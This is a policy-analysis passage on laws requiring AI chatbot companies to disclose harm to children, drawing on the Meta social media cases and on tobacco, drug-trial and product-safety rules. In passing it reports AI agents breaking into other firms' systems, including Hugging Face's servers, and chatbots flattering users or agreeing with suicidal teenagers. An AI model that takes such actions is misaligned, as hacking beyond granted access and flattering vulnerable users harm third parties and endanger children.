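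The main American commitment to audits is an accord that President Trump and six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Its standards are voluntary, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026), although Trump described the agreement as "almost like a constitution". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

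The first deadlines came out of a meeting on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that each company promised to have an outside auditor and an internal team in place by 31 December 2026 to "monitor model safety". The companies are also to announce by that day how they will introduce internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies made a weaker commitment on board oversight, saying they "will aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by the January date.

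The auditors may do little to protect children. Under the accord, they assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The December statement emphasises stopping models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, a response to recent incidents in which companies' AI agents hacked other firms. But Meta's internal rules once allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. An auditor who checked only whether those chatbots worked as intended would have found nothing wrong with such conversations.

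An auditor with a broader brief could do better, since "model safety" could include how a chatbot treats a suicidal 15-year-old. Reuters mentions no duty to publish the auditors' findings or send them to a regulator, and no penalty for missing a deadline. A company that ignored its auditor's report would face mainly embarrassment, and only if others learned of it. The accord does not cover Character Technologies and Snap, two of the companies that the FTC questioned about children, because they have not signed it.

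Meta's settlement with the states already requires an audit, but California's list of the settlement's terms does not mention chatbots, so any audit of Meta's chatbots may be voluntary.

### Access for researchers

Outside researchers can test a chatbot by opening an account with a teenager's age and seeing how it responds, as Common Sense Media and several newspapers have done. Like New Mexico's test accounts on Instagram, these tests can reveal a danger but not how many children encounter it. Finding that out requires the company's logs, which contain some of the most private things people write.

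No American law discussed here gives researchers a right to such data. SB 53 includes plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes as infrastructure for start-ups and researchers. A university could use it to run larger experiments on models it already has, but would still have no access to ChatGPT's conversations with suicidal teenagers.

The EU's Digital Services Act provides a right to internal data, but only from the largest platforms and search engines, and only after the European Commission formally designates them. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, above the 45 million threshold for designation. If designated, OpenAI would also face yearly risk assessments and audits. But the designation would apply to ChatGPT as a search engine, and OpenAI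 could argue that a private conversation about loneliness has nothing to do with search.

In Britain, a 2025 law lets ministers give researchers a right to get data from online services. That right would be most useful if it covered chatbots from the start.

Privacy is a stronger objection to sharing chatbot conversations than it was to sharing Instagram's public posts, but researchers do not need everyone's conversations. A company could run an approved test on its own logs and release only summary figures, such as the percentage of long conversations with suicidal teenagers in which the chatbot failed to suggest help. Someone independent would have to check the method, so researcher access and audits work better together.

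### Employees who speak

Much of what the public knows about Meta came from employees, and a company is less likely to hide a finding if the people who made it can safely report it. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a danger to public health or safety. A large developer must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and update them every month on what it is doing about theirs.

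According to Davis Wright Tremaine, though, the danger must result from a catastrophic risk, or the disclosure must concern a violation of the law on large models. SB 53 would therefore not protect the testers who found that the chatbot agreed with suicidal teenagers. They could rely on California's older whistleblower law if they reasonably believed the company was breaking a statute such as SB 243. If the company had adopted and published a protocol, they would have to judge for themselves, at the risk of losing their jobs, whether the protocol's poor performance was illegal.

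Cayce Savage and Jason Sattizahn, who testified about Meta's research on virtual reality, were in a similar position, since much of what they described was not obviously illegal. British law is broader and protects workers who reasonably believe that the health or safety of "any individual" is in danger and report it through the proper channels, so danger to one child is enough. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, but like California's older law, those rules require a suspected breach.

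### Federal bills and the attempt to override state law

Congress has not passed a law on what chatbot companies must disclose about children. The bill that would change chatbots most is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose to users that they are not human, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. It would also impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves.

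The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, and in May the law firm Covington reported that the bill was awaiting a full Senate vote. The offence depends partly on whether the company knew of the danger or recklessly disregarded it, so internal warnings would become important evidence for prosecutors. That could tempt a company to avoid looking for problems, though the recklessness standard is meant to cover people who deliberately avoid learning of a danger.

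In June, the House passed its own package of online child safety bills by 267 votes to 117, but the package lacks the duty of care that many senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) cited the competing Senate measure as an obstacle. A Senate committee later advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

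The Trump administration and some members of Congress want to override state AI laws. Companies reasonably object that a national service may soon have to follow a dozen slightly different rules on reminders and referrals. But almost all the American duties described above come from states, so overriding those laws without a replacement would leave very few duties in force.

The first attempt to block state AI regulation failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a proposal to Congress. JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* points out that the order cannot itself override a state law, because only Congress or a federal court can. It also reports that 36 attorneys general warned Congress of "disastrous consequences" if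 federal law overrode their states' laws.

Under the order's narrow exception for child safety, the proposal to Congress was not supposed to override otherwise lawful state laws that protect children. The exception does not mention the task force, which could still challenge those laws in court. It would also fit SB 243 much better than SB 53, which is about catastrophes and does not mention children. If a company disclosed its tests on self-harm only in its frontier report, the exception might not preserve the requirement to publish that report.

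Three proposals followed in 2026:

- In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). One safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
- The same month, the White House offered to support the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and a law against unauthorised digital replicas if Congress would block state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*.
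- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state laws but give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.

The September draft offers the most in return, because a duty of care could cover harm to a single child, and SB 53 does not cover that. The June trade looks worse for chatbot disclosure. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act would require yearly public reports, but its sponsors wrote it mainly for social media, and states might lose their chatbot reports in exchange.

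### Duties by jurisdiction

In this table, "voluntary" means that the law leaves the decision to the company.

| Jurisdiction | Assessment before release | Reports after release | Outside audit | Researcher access | Employee protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, frontier law (SB 53) | Required and public, for catastrophic risks; voluntary for other harms | Required for critical incidents, to the state in confidence | Voluntary | Voluntary | Required, for catastrophic risks and breaches of the law |
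| California, companion law (SB 243) | Published suicide protocol required; testing it is voluntary | Yearly count of referrals from July 2027, to the state and then the public | Voluntary | Voluntary | General state law, for suspected illegality |
| New York, RAISE Act | Required from 2027, for catastrophic risks | Required from 2027, within 72 hours | Voluntary | Voluntary | General state law |
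| New York, companion law | Suicide protocol required; publishing it is voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | General state law |
| United States, federal | Voluntary | Required only when the FTC asks | Voluntary; accord sets a deadline of 31 December 2026 | Voluntary | No general law for AI |
| European Union | Required for the most powerful models, to the AI Office | Required for those models, including a single death | Expected under a voluntary code; the Commission can also appoint experts | Required only for services designated under the Digital Services Act | Required, for suspected breaches |
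| United Kingdom | Required only for chatbots under the Online Safety Act | Required mainly when Ofcom asks | Voluntary unless Ofcom orders an expert report | Voluntary unless ministers create a right | General law, including danger to one person |
| Australia | Age checks required for restricted material | Required when eSafety asks | Voluntary | Voluntary | General company law |

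## How far the social media cases support mandatory disclosure for AI

Most laws on chatbots would not make a company hand over its own evidence that its product harms children. Many people who want stronger laws argue from what happened with social media. "We cannot build effective tech policy in the dark," Peter Chapman said after the March 2026 verdicts, in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Verdicts Highlight the Role of Meta and YouTube's Design*. The argument runs roughly like this:

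1. Companies learn of harm before anyone else does.
2. They have reasons to keep it to themselves.
3. Everyone else finds out late, and partly by chance.
4. AI companies are in the same position.
5. Legislators should therefore require AI companies to disclose what they know.

The social media cases are direct evidence of what Meta and its competitors knew, why they kept it quiet and when others found out. AI companies may not be in the same position, and even if they are, a disclosure law could fail to reveal evidence of harm or could discourage companies from gathering it.

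### Who learns of harm first

Companies are clearly better placed than outsiders to find patterns across millions of users. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) describes internal studies suggesting that Meta and TikTok each classed millions of American minors as showing "problematic" or "objectively harmful" use, a count that nobody outside the companies could have made.

People outside the companies knew about other harms first. Families and the police knew about sextortion, users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, and anyone on X could see Grok's images. Meta sometimes learned from outsiders too. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Jury Has Spoken on Big Tech*, 85% of clinicians in one Meta survey said that social media can be addictive, though only Meta knew how many of them shared this view.

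Companies can also choose not to investigate their products' effects. Snap did not study whether its app affected teenagers' mental health. *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) adds that YouTube does not seem to have evaluated whether its screen-time reminders help people manage their use. It also cites the school districts' claim that YouTube launched its children's app, YouTube Kids, without consulting experts about the risks.

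So it would be more accurate to say that companies are often the only ones able to find out. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk II* page similarly concludes that the companies lack motivation and transparency rather than technical ability. This version of the premise supports requiring companies to do research as well as disclose it, because a company that has done no research has no findings to disclose.

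### Why companies keep findings private

Meta had a reason to hide evidence of harm because it earns more when teenagers stay longer, and lawsuits gave it another. At the Oakland trial in August 2026, the states revealed that Instagram's in-house lawyers had removed data from a teen-safety presentation to minimise the "litigation exposure risk" for Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri. Mosseri answered, "this is all news to me", as reported in Law360's *'News To Me'*. If that was true, the person best placed to act on the data did not know the lawyers had removed it.

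A company may also have a more respectable reason for withholding research. That month, a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should not release its user research because it would be "misinterpreted and misrepresented", as it was after a famous leak (Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). The Instagram slide about "one in three teen girls" shows that his concern had some basis. But a company that fears misreading can publish the method along with the result, as Facebook eventually did with that slide.

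Secrecy also lets a company mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose it runs five studies of a feature and publishes only the two with reassuring results. The public would not know that the other three were worrying.

Meta also tried to influence what outside scientists thought. Documents unredacted in October 2026 show that it set a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt while turning down internal proposals to study teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. Meta was entitled to argue with Haidt, as many researchers do, but it was using data that neither he nor his critics could see. Tech Policy Press' *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* similarly argues that companies could dispute independent findings because the researchers had no internal data.

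Companies sometimes publish bad news, as OpenAI did about sycophancy and suicidal users. The argument for mandatory disclosure assumes only that companies' interests sometimes differ from the public's and that nobody else decides what they release, so it applies even if they are honest.

### How late the public finds out

| Starting point | End point | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's researchers present the Project Mercury pilots, September 2020 | The districts' brief makes the result public, November 2025 | 5 years 2 months |
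| The same presentation | Meta settles with the states, August 2026 | 5 years 11 months |
| Meta's staff discuss objections to romantic chatbots, February 2024 | Reuters reports the documents, January 2026 | 1 year 11 months |
| Instagram launches, October 2010 | One of the first family lawsuits, January 2022 | 11 years 3 months |
| Character.AI launches, September 2022 | Megan Garcia sues, October 2024 | 2 years 1 month |
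| ChatGPT launches, November 2022 | Adam Raine's parents sue, August 2025 | 2 years 9 months |
| ChatGPT launches, November 2022 | New York's companion chatbot law takes effect, November 2025 | 2 years 11 months |

The public could not read about the Mercury pilots until about five years after Meta's researchers presented them, by which time a child who had been 12 was 17. The settlement terms listed by California still do not require Meta to publish the study.

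Lawsuits and laws came much faster for chatbots than for Instagram, partly because lawyers and legislators could reuse ideas they had developed for social media. This doesn't show that chatbot companies revealed their evidence faster, because a family can sue over what a chatbot told their child without knowing anything about the company's research, and a legislature can act on news reports.

The fairest comparison with Mercury is Meta's own chatbots. Objections from Meta's safety staff about the chatbots became public in less than half the time Mercury took, but only because New Mexico was already suing Meta over Facebook and Instagram. A company that wasn't being sued might have kept such objections secret for much longer.

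The table also includes only studies that eventually became public. If half of all worrying studies came out after five years and the other half never did, a table like this would show only the five-year delays. We therefore can't use it to estimate how long companies typically keep such findings secret.

The Mercury disclosure depended partly on luck. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026) says of the March verdicts that "discovery is where the cases were won". With thousands of plaintiffs suing, somebody was fairly likely to obtain Meta's files eventually. A plaintiff is much less likely to obtain the files of a small chatbot company that faces one lawsuit and settles it.

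Even successful discovery can leave gaps. According to the districts' brief, less than 0.33% of Snap's teenage users were enrolled in Family Center, the company's parental controls. Chapman and Steinberg point out that the exhibit behind this figure is still sealed and that the brief does not specify the period the figure covers.

### How chatbots differ from social media

Outsiders can test chatbots more easily than Instagram, because what Instagram shows a 14-year-old depends on other people's posts and months of her own behaviour. This slightly weakens the case for mandatory disclosure. But outside testers are likely to miss dangers that appear only after months of conversation, and the company may replace the model before they publish their results.

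Stored conversations give chatbot companies an even greater advantage over outsiders than Meta had with its surveys. But companies can't detect every harm from these logs. *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Haidt worries about children's attachments to chatbots and about "cognitive offloading", or letting the chatbot do the thinking. OpenAI can see that a pupil asked for an essay but not whether she could have written it herself, which her teacher may find out first.

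The comparison is weakest on publication. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish safety test results when they release major models, whereas Meta never did anything similar for Instagram's features. However, the AI companies choose most of the tests and can publish less next time. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a Stanford project that scores AI companies on how much they disclose, treats public policy as another way to make them more open.

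Chatbots also serve many more purposes than social media. Huamani and Ortutay cite Pew Research Center figures showing that 64% of American teenagers have used chatbots, most often to look up information or get help with schoolwork, and about 12% have sought emotional support or advice. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told them that these benefits make a two-hour limit or a night-time block harder to justify than on social media. That is a good argument against restricting access, but a company can disclose a danger without limiting anyone's use of the chatbot.

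The range of uses does affect what companies should report. Suppose teenagers have a million conversations with a chatbot in a week, 20,000 of them about emotional problems, and it responds dangerously in 1,000 of those. The company could truthfully report that 99.9% of teenagers' conversations were safe, even though 5% of the emotional ones were not.

Given these differences, the comparison with Instagram is strongest for long, private conversations about a child's feelings, because the gap between what a company knows and what outsiders know is widest there.

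### Employees as a source of evidence

Employees can shorten the delay before the public learns of harm, as Frances Haugen did at Facebook. AI companies employ many researchers to study the risks of their own models, so more people may be able to notice a problem. But these researchers depend on the company for their jobs, which may discourage them from speaking out.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

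The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. The three fear that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals will discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly.

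OpenAI did not specify what the researchers had mishandled, so outsiders cannot judge which account is right. A company can have good reasons to withhold some information, such as the details of a security flaw, even from an evaluator it has invited. But OpenAI wrote the policy, investigated the alleged breach and chose the punishment.

Although the dispute was not about children, a researcher who found that a chatbot endangered teenagers would have to consider the same risk before telling anyone outside the company. If a law specified what an evaluator could see, the researcher would not have to rely on the company's interpretation of its policy.

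### Three earlier disclosure rules

Governments have dealt with hidden evidence of harm before. Tobacco settlements required cigarette companies to release old internal files, drug companies had to list their trials in public registers in advance, and product safety law requires companies to warn promptly about dangerous goods.

In 1963 the chief lawyer of the cigarette company Brown & Williamson wrote in a private memo that nicotine is addictive. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress they did not believe nicotine was addictive. A lawsuit by Minnesota then forced the industry to hand over tens of millions of pages, and settlements in 1998 required the companies to publish documents from the lawsuits. Researchers have used them ever since to study what the industry knew and how its lawyers controlled its science.

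The documents came out 35 years after that memo, and the companies could still withhold legally privileged material. The archive also could not include results from research that a company had stopped. In 1984 Philip Morris closed the laboratory where Victor DeNoble had found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine. He described the work to Congress ten years later.

*Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (Shahid, 2026) recounts that the 1998 tobacco settlement with most of the states was worth more than $200 billion and also banned some forms of advertising. Juvaria Shahid, a legal fellow at Tech Justice Law, thinks the comparison with Meta is poor because Meta's algorithms collect data about users and keep changing. Such changes also matter for disclosure, because a 20-month-old test of a chatbot may describe a model that nobody uses any more, whereas cigarettes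 change slowly enough that a 20-year-old memo about them can still be useful.

In June 2004, New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline over the antidepressant Paxil. He alleged that the company had run at least five studies of the drug in children and adolescents but published only one, and had withheld results that cast doubt on whether it worked and suggested it might increase suicidal thinking. GlaxoSmithKline denied wrongdoing but settled that August for $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its trials online.

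Weeks later, the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would soon refuse to publish trials that companies had not registered before enrolling patients. In 2007 Congress made it compulsory to register many trials and report their results. A company has to list the trial before it knows the result, so outsiders can notice if the result never appears. If a similar register had existed for experiments on social media users, US senators could have asked Facebook about Mercury by name in 2020.

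But registration does not apply to the earliest drug trials, and a similar exemption for pilots would have excluded Mercury. Compliance is also incomplete. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues at Oxford found in *The Lancet* in 2020 that companies and universities had reported results on time for only 41% of the trials then due, and at all for 64%. Published results can mislead as well. The one Paxil study that had been published described the drug as effective and well tolerated in adolescents, but a 2015 reanalysis of the underlying data in *The BMJ* found that the drug was neither.

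American manufacturers of consumer products must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission if they have information reasonably suggesting that a product has a defect that could cause a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. They must report within 24 hours, even if they are not yet certain, though they normally have up to ten working days to investigate first.

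Some companies still report hazards late. Peloton began receiving reports in December 2018 of people and objects being pulled under its Tread+ treadmill, but did not notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission until March 2021. By then it had more than 150 reports, including one of a child's death. It later agreed to pay a penalty of about $19 million.

The law also limits what the commission can tell the public about a named product. In 2019 the commission mistakenly sent *Consumer Reports* unredacted records about infant deaths in a Fisher-Price sleeper, the Rock 'n Play. Days after the magazine reported the deaths, Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million of the sleepers. Until then, parents could not see what the records showed, much as parents will not see the full audits of Meta.

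| Rule | What it brought out | What it missed | What it would have meant for Mercury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening tobacco documents | Decades of internal research and legal strategy | Privileged files and results from research that companies had stopped | Disclosure only after a lawsuit |
| Registering drug trials | The existence of studies, before anyone knew the results | Early trials and many late results | A public entry at the start, unless pilots were exempt |
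| Reporting dangerous products | Warnings about specific hazards, sometimes within days | Hazards a company had not noticed or had reported late | Probably nothing, since Meta thought the pilot was flawed |

For chatbots, a register would be most useful for planned studies, such as an experiment on whether heavy use makes teenagers lonelier. A rule requiring companies to report findings quickly would be better for a test showing that a chatbot had begun to agree with suicidal teenagers. Congress wrote the existing product law for physical goods, so it may well not cover chatbots.

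### Would disclosure discourage research?

Many critics worry that companies will learn to avoid research that could produce awkward findings. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both March trials, said that internal research teams once had relative freedom but no longer seemed to, according to Tech Defused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms*. The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* extends the concern to AI, where many questions about long-term effects on users are still open.

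Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* cites a precedent from the early internet. The online service Prodigy moderated its message boards to make them suitable for families. A court held that this made Prodigy a publisher, liable for whatever it failed to remove, so companies were safer not moderating at all. Congress passed Section 230 partly to remove that incentive. A company that studies children could face a similar problem, because each worrying study may help someone sue it.

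The experience of Meta's researchers suggests this concern is justified. But Meta tightened control over research after a leak and while facing lawsuits, when it had no general duty to disclose. A law that covered only the studies a company chose to do could make the problem worse.

Legislators could instead require the research itself, for example by making every large chatbot company test each year whether its model still refers a suicidal teenager to help after 300 messages. No company could then gain an advantage by not doing the research. The US drug regulator already has a similar power under a 2003 law, which lets it require companies to study some drugs in children.

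Required tests find only what legislators or regulators thought to look for. Meta's researchers designed Mercury because they were curious about something no law required them to measure. Congress could encourage voluntary research by limiting the use of its results in court. But most of the evidence about Meta came out through lawsuits, so that protection could do the public more harm than good.

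### Is the threat of lawsuits enough?

Another objection is that lawsuits already give companies a reason to measure and reduce harm. Amy Mushahwar, a partner at the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, expects the verdicts to make social media and generative AI companies reassess the safety of their products. "You should have metrics if you have a safety program," she said in Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments*.

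The threat of lawsuits is large enough to get a company's attention. One estimate put Meta's possible liability to the states at $1.4 trillion (Cobb, 2026, *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement*). Stan reported that OpenAI was facing more than 20 lawsuits by June 2026. Lawsuits can also force a company to change its product or compensate a family, which a disclosure law by itself cannot do.

A lawsuit usually can't begin until someone has been harmed. A company can settle before its files become public, as Character Technologies did, and an appeal court may reverse the verdicts against Meta and YouTube. A small company with little money may also have less to fear from a verdict than Meta does.

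Legislation has also been slow. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial*, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal first introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. Almost five years later, nearly as long as Mercury remained secret, it is still not law. This is a reason to keep both routes open, particularly since regular safety figures would give families a better idea of what to ask for in court.

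### Reports that reveal little

Evidence from Europe partly supports critics who expect disclosure to become paperwork. Chapman and Steinberg compared the companies' 2025 risk assessments under the Digital Services Act with documents from the American lawsuits. The assessments listed safety tools but omitted the data needed to judge whether the tools worked.

The companies had much of that data. Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not turn on an optional reminder to take a break. TikTok's managers initially required new screen-time tools to reduce use by no more than 5%. Snap initially wanted Family Center to be "a feature we can point regulators, interested parents, and press to".

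Some of the documents are several years old and describe American users, so they do not prove that a particular European report was false. But it is hard to see why a company would describe a safety tool to a regulator without saying how many people use it. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society groups, found that Meta's assessments of Facebook and Instagram were "nearly identical" despite differences in who uses the two platforms and how.

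AI laws could have the same problem. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which is about disclosing training data, warns that such rules may be easy to adopt but give consumers no protection they can act on. It also describes an "enforcement gap", drawing on experience with nutrition labels.

These failures are a reason to write the law differently. A regulator could ask how many teenagers used each protection, what happened to them and how the company knows, instead of asking the company to describe its protections. It would also have to reject incomplete answers. After several years of assessments, the European Commission is only now challenging some of the weakest analysis, so good questions may not be enough.

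### Privacy, trade secrets and competition

Reason's *A Jury Hit Meta With a $375 Million Verdict* (2026) objects that the age checks and limits on encryption New Mexico wanted would make it easier for governments to monitor people and expose users to identity thieves. The objection to limiting encryption doesn't apply to disclosure, since a company can publish a total without weakening encryption. Age checks are more relevant, because OpenAI cannot report how many suicidal users are under 18 without some way of estimating their ages. If it also published the likely error, it could give an approximate figure based on predicted ages, which would be less intrusive than asking everyone for identification.

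Trade secrets should not prevent a company from publishing the percentage of conversations in which its safeguards failed, because a competitor could not build a model from that figure. The exact test questions are more sensitive, and if they were published, a company could train its model to pass them. A regulator or auditor could keep the questions secret and publish the results.

Disclosure might also make companies race harder if it revealed how far ahead a competitor was. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges this risk for models that companies use internally, but considers it minimal because regulators and other outsiders could oversee developers better. This judgement is more convincing for a confidential report to a regulator than for one that competitors can read.

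### From harm to children to catastrophic risk

Evidence about teenagers and Instagram is a weak basis for predicting whether an AI company would hide signs that its model could help build a biological weapon. The harm to teenagers was common enough for Meta to survey and count. AI companies have to judge the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened mainly from tests of what a model can do and from smaller incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

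AI companies have some of the same incentives as Meta, since a company competing to release a model first has a reason to play down a result that would delay the release. But the companies most concerned about catastrophic risks have published results from their tests for those risks, which Meta did not do with its findings on teenagers. Meta's conduct is a reason to check what AI companies report, but not evidence that they are hiding a catastrophic danger.

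The case for disclosure before release is nonetheless stronger for catastrophic risks, because a lawsuit afterwards would be of little use. This argument rests on the size of the possible harm, so it would hold even if Meta had hidden nothing. Disclosure about catastrophic risks would also cover different information from disclosure about harm to children. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes reporting on internal models' capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance, but parents could not learn from those reports how a chatbot treats vulnerable children.

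Dana Suskind, a professor of surgery and pediatrics at the University of Chicago, also argues for testing first where children are concerned. She told Huamani and Ortutay that the mistake with social media was to release it to a population and look for harm afterwards. Kristin Bride, who became a campaigner after her teenage son's death, asked them about AI, "How are we going to get at what we don't know is coming?" A disclosure law can reveal only what a company has already found. Required testing can reveal more, but only if somebody thinks of the right test.
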